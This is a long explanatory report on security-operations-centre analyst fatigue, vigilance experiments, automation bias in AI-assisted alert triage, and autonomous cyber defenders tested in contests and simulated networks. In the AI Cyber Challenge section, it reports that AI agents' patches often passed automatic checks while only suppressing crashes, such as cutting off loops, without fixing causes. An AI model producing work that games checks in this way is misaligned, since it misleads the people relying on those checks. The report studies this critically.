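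In a separate workforce report from SANS Institute, 27% of organisations said they had suffered breaches as a direct result of gaps in their staff's capabilities, and 47% said that skills shortages had increased burnout. The organisations judged the cause of the breaches themselves, and a capability gap may have little to do with tiredness if, for example, nobody knew how to secure a cloud service.

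There is even less evidence on night shifts. Dykstra and Paul cite a 2013 US Air Force study that found shift work, shift changes and long hours contributed to stress and burnout among its cyber operators. Yang (2024) presented data from the supercomputing centre showing that staff mostly discovered attacks during analysts' working hours, so an attack that begins at night may go unnoticed until morning. This could be because night analysts are tired, or equally because there are few or none on shift.

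### How often are analysts wrong?

To connect fatigue with missed attacks, researchers would need to know how analysts' accuracy changes during a shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* defines this change as accuracy at the start of the shift minus accuracy after a given number of hours. It offers no measurements of the change, only the perceptions that Alahmadi and colleagues collected and similar reports from practitioners.

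*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) shows that few studies have tested analysts directly. Their search found 55 studies of security staff that dealt with false alarms and explanations. Of these, 34 relied on interviews and nine on questionnaires, while only seven had people carry out a field exercise.

They then tested twelve full-time analysts at a European SOC, who judged six cases built from real alarms in that SOC and explained each decision in writing. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Their experience and confidence did not predict how accurate their explanations were, which is another reason to be cautious about the NSA operators' self-ratings.

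An error rate of one in six is high for people who knew they were taking part in a study, although the researchers had chosen some of the cases to be difficult. The study did not compare fresh analysts with tired ones, so it cannot show whether fatigue contributed to the errors. A SOC could make that comparison fairly cheaply by staging harmless test attacks at random hours and recording which ones its analysts catch. Until SOCs publish such results, the claim that tired analysts miss more attacks rests on laboratory experiments, evidence from other jobs and common sense. The claim is very probably true, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

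### What analysts hand to a language model

If much of the strain comes from repetitive work, software could take over some of that work without taking over the decisions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied how analysts chose to use a language model. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors customers' networks around the clock, sent 3,090 usable queries to OpenAI's GPT-4 during real investigations. More than half of the analysts were tier 1.

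Analysts mostly asked for help with understanding and writing. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening*, 31% of queries were about computer commands and 22% were about text. An analyst might paste in an obscure command from a log and ask what it did, or ask for a clearer version of a message to a customer. Most conversations took one to three exchanges. Analysts rarely asked the model to decide whether an alert was a real attack. The *AI cybersecurity study* from CSIRO, the Australian science agency that ran the research with eSentire, says they preferred evidence and context for making their own decisions.

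This restraint was partly due to the trial's design. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it could hardly have triaged an alert. The analysts were also volunteers who averaged fewer than two queries a week each, and a few accounted for much of the use. Singh and colleagues analysed what people asked, not whether the answers were right or saved time. Newer models can also do far more than the GPT-4 of 2023.

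Analysts in the university SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* handed over more. Two researchers who worked there as analysts built an AI agent that looks up suspicious addresses, searches the logs, identifies the computer involved and its owner, and drafts a report. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them, so a failed run wastes time without doing any damage. A person still decides whether to close the ticket. Over four months, analysts reused the agent's output in more than 90% of the cases in which they ran it, and its heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket. (The estimate relies on analysts' own reports of how long the work took by hand.)

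The researchers concluded that analysts adopted the agent largely because they could check its work. The agent set out its evidence as a human analyst would, and later added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. But copying a report into a ticket doesn't prove that anyone checked it, and people tend to accept a machine's advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. As the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) delegated more to language models, they became less concerned about false alarms and more about real attacks they might miss by relying on the model.

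### Ranking alerts by risk

A simpler way to reduce the load is to put likely attacks at the top of the queue. Risk-based alerting, which SOCs have used since about 2018, scores an alert partly by what else has happened on the same machine. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data may each be harmless, but all three on one computer within a day suggest that malware is sending files out. The method needs no language model, and anyone can see why an alert received its score.

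Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues published the first systematic test of risk-based alerting, *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, in September 2026. They combined five signs of an attack: the severity assigned by the detection rule, many alerts close together, many different types of alert close together, rare types of alert, and alerts that don't recur on a regular schedule. Variety in alert types was the most useful sign. Rarity and irregularity, each used alone, did no better than chance.

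Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across eight datasets, the combined score averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. To avoid overstating the method's accuracy, the researchers tested it on each dataset using weights they had set with the other seven. In the dataset with the smallest share of real alerts, 44 out of 9,186, an analyst who read only the top tenth of the list would have seen 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the list had been ranked by severity.

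That analyst would still have read about 876 false alerts, or 20 for every real one. Real alerts are nearly 50 times rarer at the Illinois supercomputing centre than in this dataset, so even a ranking that put all of them in the top tenth would leave about a thousand false alerts there for every real one. Most of the test data also came from simulated networks. The method did very well on the only dataset that contained a real company's normal activity, but the researchers staged the attack in it.

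The method is also slow. The best version scores an alert using what happens before and after it, so the score isn't final for about half an hour. By then, on CrowdStrike's figures, the average criminal intruder has reached a second machine. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, which allows an immediate score, average performance fell to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity. This version was nearly perfect on three datasets but close to guessing on two. They call the loss manageable, which seems to understate it.

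The test shows that the method can shorten the list of alerts worth reading, but no analysts took part, so it doesn't show whether the method reduces fatigue. Analysts who distrust the ranking may still check the alerts at the bottom.

### Rest, staff or machines

Paul and Dykstra found that fatigue grew with the length of the operation, and they suggested reviewing breaks, schedules and how long operations last. The NSA changed some of its policies after the first survey. Shorter shifts, however, require more people and more handovers.

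Reducing harmless alarms has fewer drawbacks, and it would help defensive software as much as people. Software doesn't get tired, but it receives the same alerts. If 99 of every 100 alarms are harmless, a program that disconnects a computer after every alarm will be wrong 99 times out of 100, and staff will switch it off, as they did at Target. An organisation whose analysts are exhausted by false alarms is therefore in a poor position to let software act on them. It would do better to fix the rules that cause false alarms, tell the SOC about changes to the network, and use software to gather evidence on the remaining alarms and rank them.

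Even with rest and better alerts, analysts are too slow for the fastest intruders, and no one can respond when the office is empty. In those cases, the argument for a machine defender is based on speed and coverage and doesn't depend on operator fatigue.

Fatigue adds to the case for the narrow automation that Hutchins recommends. When a type of alert is almost never false, requiring a person's approval prevents very few mistakes, and a tired person may respond late or miss the alert.

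## Attention and reliance on machine advice: controlled experiments

During a real shift, an analyst's tiredness changes along with the number of alerts, the time of night and who else is on duty. Experimenters can hold most of these factors steady and change one thing at a time. Psychologists have used such experiments since the 1940s to measure how well people watch for rare signals. More recently, companies and researchers have tested what analysts do when an AI system advises them, including when its advice is wrong.

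### The clock test

In the Second World War, British radar operators watched their screens for German submarines. They were trained and motivated, yet they began to miss blips after about half an hour, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes the test he devised. A pointer moved around a blank clock face one small step a second. At random moments it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to press a button. The double jumps were easy to see, but correct detections fell by 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour session.

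Mackworth reported the vigilance decrement in 1948, and hundreds of laboratory studies have since found it too. The usual explanation is that telling signals from non-signals without a rest uses up attention faster than it recovers. However, *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* reports very little decline in a task that relied more on thinking than on eyesight.

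MITRE's *The Watching*, a review of this research, reports that the wartime decline was greatest when signals were brief. A radar blip fades, but a SOC alert stays in the queue until someone deals with it, so an analyst whose attention lapses for ten seconds usually sees the alert ten seconds late rather than missing it. The greater danger is that a tired analyst reads the alert and dismisses it, which the clock test does not measure.

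### Forty minutes at a cyber display

*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) moved the test to a screen of network traffic. Its 24 volunteers, recruited from a US Air Force base and the surrounding area, watched two columns of internet addresses, each with a port number (which identifies a service on a computer). A new line appeared at the top every 7.5 seconds for half the volunteers and every 3.75 seconds for the other half. If an address and port in the new line matched a pair already in the same column, the volunteer had three seconds to press the space bar. Depending on the group, 5% or 20% of new lines contained a match. Six volunteers worked under each combination of speed and frequency for 40 minutes.

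On average, participants caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. The four groups differed a good deal.

| Updates | Matches | Caught in minutes 1–10 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Rare (5%) | 88% | 96% | 75% |
| Slow | Common (20%) | 96% | 89% | 80% |
| Fast | Rare (5%) | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| Fast | Common (20%) | 77% | 77% | 78% |

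The average decline is statistically significant, but the figures for single groups are unreliable. In the group with slow updates and rare matches, each of the six people saw only four matches in ten minutes, or 24 in total, so the drop from 96% to 75% amounts to five more missed matches. The group with fast updates and common matches did not get worse.

Sawyer and colleagues suggested 30-minute shifts. Eight hours would then require sixteen turns at the screen with a handover after each, which is impossible for a SOC with one analyst on duty at night. They acknowledged that a program could have found the matches, but they meant the task to represent a new kind of attack for which nobody has yet written a detection rule.

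In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) had 25 cyber security workers and trainee analysts spend an hour at three screens, looking for flickering icons, rating alerts on a memorised scale, and reporting any address that produced too many alerts. When the difficulty stayed at its maximum, 24 of the 25 improved over the hour. Performance declined in a second version, but that version grew steadily harder, which could explain the decline without any loss of vigilance. The researchers took the two results together as evidence that their test measures vigilance. However, their own criterion for a valid vigilance task is that performance falls with time, and it rose in the only version that kept the difficulty constant.

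Practice probably accounts for some of the improvement, since the participants had only watched a demonstration beforehand. Varied work may also hold people's attention better than waiting for a pointer to jump. If so, the vigilance decrement is a bigger problem for someone watching a quiet screen at night than for an analyst investigating one case after another.

### Rare attacks

Among the volunteers with fast updates in the Air Force experiment, those looking for rare matches caught 60% in the first ten minutes, when they had hardly had time to tire, while those looking for common matches caught 77%. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call a prevalence effect.

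*Hacking The Human* found the same effect in email. Participants in a simulated clerical job handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. At the lowest rate, each person received only three attacks. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, about one alert in 10,000 is real, which is a hundredth of the lowest rate in the experiment. An experiment at the centre's rate would need tens of thousands of alerts per participant to measure the effect.

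This problem affects rested analysts too, so rest does not solve it. Sawyer and colleagues considered planting artificial signals among the real ones, but noted that this also increases false alarms. They also pointed out that an attacker could exploit the effect by flooding a network with harmless events designed to set off its detection software, making the one real attack rarer among the alerts. Ranking alerts by risk does the opposite, because it raises the share of real attacks among the alerts people read first.

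### Lost sleep

People who work at night often sleep too little during the day. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, measured how lack of sleep affects attention. They allowed healthy adults four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and kept another group awake for three nights. In one test, participants pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared on a screen, at unpredictable intervals. After two weeks of six hours or less a night, people were as impaired as those who had gone up to two nights without sleep.

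The participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then changed little, while their performance kept getting worse. People who are short of sleep for weeks may therefore underestimate how impaired they are, which is another reason to be cautious about operators' self-reported fatigue. The experiment tested how quickly people pressed a button, which is only a small part of triage, so it cannot show how many more real alerts a sleepy analyst would dismiss.

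### The ironies of automation

If people are bad at watching, having them supervise software that watches instead may not solve the problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to check that the automation is working, which is a vigilance task. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that nobody can do such a task well for long when almost nothing happens.

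Skills fade when people don't use them, so an operator who has to take over when something unusual goes wrong will be out of practice. If the designers chose a computer because it decides faster than a person or weighs more information, the operator cannot check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether the results look reasonable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

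A SOC that hands alert triage to an AI agent faces the same problems. Approving the agent's decisions all night may be duller than making them, and no less tiring. Junior analysts also learn what is normal on a network by triaging its alerts. If the agent does the triage, it is unclear how future tier 2 analysts would learn what normal looks like.

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from failed automation the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested it with a simulated expert system that advised people on driving routes and then stopped working. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well, and those with a poorer understanding took longer to decide what to do. (The name is a little confusing here, because people can have this problem while they are formally on the loop, with time and authority to intervene.)

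A heavier workload makes people worse at supervising automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines and sometimes failed to report a fault. People caught these failures efficiently when monitoring the engines was their only task. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, they missed many more, especially if the automation had been consistently reliable until then. This is known as complacency. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. It is fairly sensible for an overloaded person to stop checking a reliable machine, but they may then miss its errors.

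### Following wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst disconnects a healthy server on an agent's recommendation. If the analyst instead misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as an intruder the agent had cleared, that is an error of omission.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI in general.

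Training may help people judge machine advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were less prone to bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Attendance at West Point was not random, so the difference may come from who applies there rather than what they learn. The cadets also completed only a short survey, with no queue of other work.

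Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance, so both groups might have relied on the algorithm more if they had seen its advice first.

People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

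Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate automation can still be safer overall. Suppose one system misses 10% of attacks and its supervisor overlooks 30% of those, while a better system misses 2% and its supervisor, who has stopped checking carefully, overlooks 80%. The share of attacks that get past both system and supervisor falls from 3% to 1.6%, but the share that the supervisor stops also falls, from 7% to 0.4%.

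### Trials of AI assistants

Early trials of AI assistants for analysts measured speed and accuracy but gave little attention to the assistants' mistakes. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft tested its own product on 147 security professionals and 149 novices. Each person investigated two staged attacks, and a randomly chosen half had the assistant. The assistant made professionals 7% more accurate and about 23% faster, and novices 35% more accurate and 26% faster. Novices with the assistant scored 9.7 out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions, slightly higher than professionals without it, who scored 9.1.

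Edelman and colleagues acknowledged that these questions closely matched what the product could do. Participants also wrote a summary of the incident, and could paste in the assistant's version. A language model graded the summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts they included, but Microsoft did not ask it to look for false statements, so an invented detail would not have lowered the score.

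The novices believed that the assistant had saved them 38 minutes, but people without it took only five minutes longer. Part of this gap arose because some of the people without it gave up early. The gap is still a reason to be wary of other time savings based on users' estimates, including those from the university SOC.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, reported larger gains from a trial it ran in the summer of 2025 with Dropzone AI, which sells the tested tool. The Alliance randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two alerts with or without the tool. Those with the tool were 45% faster and 22% more accurate on one alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the other. The Alliance did the analysis and says that Dropzone had no influence on it.

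The announcement also says that users of the tool resisted fatigue, because their second reports were as detailed as their first, while the other group's became 27% less detailed. Two investigations are a weak test of fatigue, and a tool that gathers the evidence can supply as much detail the second time even if its user is tired. The announcement gives no results for cases in which the tool was wrong.

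### When the agent is wrong

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most informative trial, which Microsoft ran in 2025. It tested an AI agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. Another group had the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it. A control group had the emails in random order. Microsoft paid more to analysts who were both fast and accurate.

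The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono added false verdicts. Each queue included one harmless email that the agent appeared to label malicious and one malicious email that it appeared to label harmless, with a plausible explanation taken from another message. The analysts who saw the verdicts had been told that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

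| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with the agent | Analysts wrong, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts were nearly three times as likely to miss it as the control group. Each person saw one such email, and about 26 of 56 analysts missed it, compared with 9 of 52 people in the control group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Wrongly flagging a safe email had no clear effect. The analysts took longer over malicious emails than the control group did and did not simply accept the agent's warnings, but they were less careful when it marked an email as safe.

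Some of the extra misses may be due to the order of the queue rather than trust in the agent. The wrongly cleared email appeared among 19 harmless ones, after all the suspicious emails, while the control group saw malicious emails throughout. A prevalence effect would produce extra misses even without any verdicts. A comparison with the group that had the same order but no verdicts could settle the question, but Bono's results for the planted errors compare only the other two groups.

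Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This is a calculation for a different way of working, the one the product uses, in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and no person reads it. About 83% of the gain comes from not reading those emails. The calculation also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, as it did on the study's 93 emails, only 11 of which were malicious. With the 80% accuracy that Microsoft usually measures, and more malicious emails in the queue, the gain is 3.1 times. Analysts who read the whole queue took about 50 minutes with the agent and 57 without it, which could be chance. (Bono labels these times as seconds per email, but they only add up as minutes for the whole queue.)

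The trial's figures suggest that having analysts read the emails the agent has cleared would help if the agent catches only 80% of malicious emails, although Bono concludes that there is little benefit because analysts mostly agree with the agent. Out of 100 malicious emails, the agent would flag 80, and analysts would confirm 70 of those. If they also read the emails it had cleared, they would catch about 11 of the remaining 20. The control group caught 79%. The difference from 70% was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. Reading the cleared emails would take most of the analysts' time, so a SOC might reasonably decide against it, but then nobody would catch the malicious emails the agent missed.

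### Explanations and confidence scores

According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, explanations of an AI system's answers can increase over-reliance, although developers often hope they will help people notice when the system is wrong. The same research found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

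Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence bar alone, 71% with a short written rationale, and 78% with a "what if" panel, which might explain that an alert would rank lower if its source were not on a list of known threats. Accuracy was highest, at 82%, with a confidence bar and an optional rationale, but this was not significantly better than the panel. Written rationales were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Each person judged only four alerts with each kind of explanation. Nobody worked without AI, so the study cannot show whether any of the explanations is better than having no assistant. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

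Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) point out in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* that an alert with a low confidence score can still warrant escalation, because missing an attack usually costs much more than investigating a false alarm. If a miss costs ten times as much, an analyst should escalate any alert whose probability of being real is at least 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. An alert scored at 30% should therefore be escalated, even though the score looks low. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated an analyst who escalates only above 70%, and found many more missed attacks than with the cost-based threshold. That result follows largely from the rule they gave the simulated analyst. Their paper includes a plan for a study with people but no results from one, so it does not show how real analysts read such scores.

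### From the laboratory to the night shift

The most worrying result is that analysts miss attacks an agent has cleared. It comes from working professionals, not student volunteers, handling real emails, but they used an unfamiliar tool for less than an hour. After several months, analysts might know which emails the agent gets wrong, or they might have stopped checking because it had been right so often. Lyell and Coiera's finding makes the second outcome seem more likely.

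The vigilance experiments resemble SOC work less closely. Guidetti and colleagues' review cites a study of US Air Force cyber defenders who worked 10.5 hours a day with very few breaks, and suggests that a 40-minute laboratory task might have been a welcome rest for people like them. Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020) note in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* that many vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding, and they leave open whether the results apply to busy offices. The results probably apply best to the quietest part of a night shift.

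Differences between analysts may also be larger than the effects these experiments measure. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three working analysts triaged the same unranked queue and escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of the alerts. Their agreement was close to chance. Four analysts made 13,798 decisions in the whole study. If their sessions lasted about 45 minutes each, as planned, they averaged less than two seconds per alert, which is too little time to investigate much. A SOC that compares an AI agent with one human analyst will still get a different answer depending on which analyst it picks.

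*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes an experiment that would fill several of these gaps. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while researchers vary the model's explanations and confidence scores. Running the experiment at both the start and the end of a night shift would also test the effect of fatigue. A SOC that already uses an agent could get some evidence sooner by planting known attacks among the alerts the agent has closed and counting how many the reviewers find.

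## What machine defenders can do: contests and simulated networks

A machine defender acting alone has to judge how much harm a mistake would do, which an AI system advising an analyst can leave to the analyst. Researchers have mostly tested autonomous defenders in contests and simulated networks, where shutting down the wrong computer loses points but harms nobody.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

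On 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas, seven machines played capture the flag, a hacking game in which every team runs the same flawed programs and tries to protect its own copies while breaking into everyone else's. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised the contest, called the Cyber Grand Challenge. No person could help a machine during play. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive records 96 rounds in just over nine hours, or less than six minutes a round.

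The machines had never seen the programs before. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on a later contest, names fuzzing and symbolic execution as two of the techniques they used to find flaws. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and uses the program's own checks to work out which value would reach a given line of code. It can get past a password check that might take a fuzzer billions of guesses. Once a machine found a flaw, it could rewrite its own copy of the program to remove the flaw, and build an attack that took control of a rival's copy or read secret data from it.

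The organisers also sent each program ordinary requests and measured how well it answered, because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. They scored each program by multiplying its availability, a security factor that was twice as high if no rival broke in, and a factor for successful attacks on rivals. A patch that kept every attacker out but halved availability therefore gained nothing. Installing a patch also took the program out of service for a round.

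Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points, 3% more than the runner-up, according to Communications of the ACM. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) pointed out that Mayhem was idle for about the last 30 rounds because game data was reaching it too slowly. Its programs kept running, though, and availability was worth so much that a defender could do well by leaving working services alone.

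The next day Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacking conference, against some of the best human teams in the world. Mike Walker, DARPA's programme manager, said that anything but last place would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last, although it pulled ahead of human teams many times during play, according to LegitBS (2016), which ran the tournament. In ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, members of Mayhem's team blamed technical problems and the different kind of game. The machine contest had roughly 100 programs of mostly easy to medium difficulty, which suited Mayhem better than the human contest's perhaps a dozen harder ones.

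The Cyber Grand Challenge left out most of what a SOC does. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest, with no staff logging in and no harmless activity that looked like an attack. The programs that rivals would target were known in advance, so each machine had far less to triage than a SOC does.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. Systems still had to find and patch flaws, but they no longer attacked rivals. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source software, including the network tool Wireshark. Language models read the code, suggested where flaws might be and wrote patches, while fuzzers, an older kind of tool, also searched for flaws. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled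 on past ones. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two. Later answers earned less, and systems that submitted many wrong answers lost points.

The seven systems in the final together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them, though Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and 12 patches. Team Atlanta's winning system failed without warning on every challenge from one Java project, which contained seven of the planted flaws.

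A patch took 45 minutes on average, and DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the team that came second, shows that a task is any successful submission, such as a proof that a flaw exists or a correct verdict on a bug report. The seven systems spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure is too high for a single system, because the seven often worked on the same flaws. The cost of one system fixing one flaw is probably between $152 and $8,300.

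Much of the ranking depended on reliability. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4, but Trail of Bits and the third-placed team had both stopped making progress partway through. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Another team's central scheduler ran out of memory, after which its system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and nothing else. An organisation that relies on a machine defender at night needs a way to notice when it has stopped working, and people are poorly suited to that kind of monitoring, as Bainbridge argued in 1983.

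About 16% of the winner's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were incorrect. Zhang and colleagues then gave two simpler AI agents the proof of each flaw and asked them for patches. Human experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches that had passed every automatic check, and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

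Checking the two agents' 110 patches took about two person-weeks, or some 44 minutes per patch. The competing systems took almost exactly as long to produce one, so if an organisation wants a person to check every patch, the reviewers may be the bottleneck. The contest used models from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but the time a person needs to check a patch won't fall by as much.

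Nobody was attacking the software during the contest. The contest's 45 minutes is fast compared with the day or two that attackers often take to use published attack code, provided that users install the patch. A patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

### Training a defender in a simulated network

In 2021, defence researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States began the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions on removing intruders. Entrants write or train a defender for a simulated network, usually by reinforcement learning.

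The second challenge, in 2022, had 13 machines in three zones: office computers, company servers, and an operational zone with a server that the attacker wanted to disrupt. Each turn, the defender received an observation that listed any signs of scanning or attack on each machine and whether an intruder seemed to control it. The observation could be incomplete, so an intruder might control a machine without the defender knowing.

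The defender then chose one action: inspect a machine more closely, delete malicious programs from it, restore it from a clean copy, set up a decoy service to mislead the attacker, or wait. Once the intruder had administrator rights, deleting programs no longer worked and the defender had to restore the machine.

The rules attached a penalty to each bad outcome.

| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
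| Intruder has administrator rights on an office computer | 0.1 per turn |
| Intruder has administrator rights on a server | 1 per turn |
| Intruder disrupts the operational server | 10 per turn |
| Defender restores any machine | 1 each time |

The last penalty represents lost service, since nobody can use a machine while the defender is restoring it. An untrained defender acts almost at random. Over many thousands of games, the training program adjusts the defender to favour actions that led to smaller losses, so it learns how much disruption a given level of suspicion justifies.

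Suppose 20 turns remain and an office computer looks suspicious. The defender loses 2 points if an intruder stays there until the end, and 1 point if it restores the machine. It should restore the machine only if the chance of a real intrusion is above 50%, leaving aside the danger that the intruder moves on to a server. With no penalty for restoring, the defender would learn to wipe machines on the slightest suspicion, and with a penalty of 50 points it would leave intruders alone. Whoever sets the penalties therefore makes part of the decision that an analyst would otherwise make during the attack. A hospital and an online shop would need different penalties, and somebody at each would have to choose them.

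Entrants faced scripted attackers. One knew the way to the operational server and went straight there, while another took over each zone before moving to the next. A third did nothing, so any points lost against it came from the defender's own needless actions. SOCs could copy this useful test by running a new defender for a week on a network they believe to be clean and counting what it would have shut down.

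Entrants knew the attackers' scripts in advance and could prepare for them. One leading entry in the first challenge trained a separate defender for each of the two attackers, plus a controller that identified which attacker it faced. This is a good way to win the contest, but real intruders are not limited to two known scripts.

The fourth challenge added simulated employees, who used services and sometimes opened phishing emails or set off false alarms. Defenders lost points whenever the employees could not do their work, including when a defender had blocked their traffic. This is closer to the problem SOCs have. But a simulator contains only the side effects its designers thought of. In a real network, disconnecting a server may stop a payroll system that nobody knew depended on it.

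### Twenty-three contests between AI agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time in a game on the training site Hack The Box. Two teams each received an identical vulnerable Linux machine. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to break into the opponent's. All the agents ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A match lasted 15 minutes. The site awarded points for reaching secret files on the other machine and deducted points when a team's own services went down.

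Twenty-three matches with two teams each gave 46 attempts at defence and 46 at attack. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 of their attempts (54.3%), and attackers got in on 13 of theirs (28.3%). Nobody knows what share of all the flaws defenders patched, because the site does not publish a list of the flaws in its machines. The 54.3% is sometimes misread as that share.

The defenders' 54.3% is significantly higher than the attackers' 28.3%, but the advantage disappears when Balassone and colleagues define defensive success more strictly. Only 11 defenders (23.9%) patched a flaw and kept their services fully available, and only seven (15.2%) also kept the opponent out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

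They describe this as near-parity between attack and defence, which goes further than their data allow. On the strictest definition, the results are compatible with attackers being anywhere from 4 percentage points behind to 30 points ahead. Comparing the two rates is also odd, because patching one flaw and breaking into a machine are different tasks, and the defender began with full administrator access while the attacker had only an address.

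A more direct question is whether patching kept attackers out. The match-by-match results make it possible to check.

| Defended machines | Number | Opponent got in | Services fully available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 8 (32%) | 11 (44%) |
| Defender patched nothing | 21 | 5 (24%) | 14 (67%) |

Attackers got into the patched machines slightly more often, and those machines were less likely to keep all their services running. With so few matches, both differences could be due to chance. Machines with obvious flaws are also easier both to patch and to attack, and some patches may have come after the break-ins. Still, the figures contain no evidence that the patches helped.

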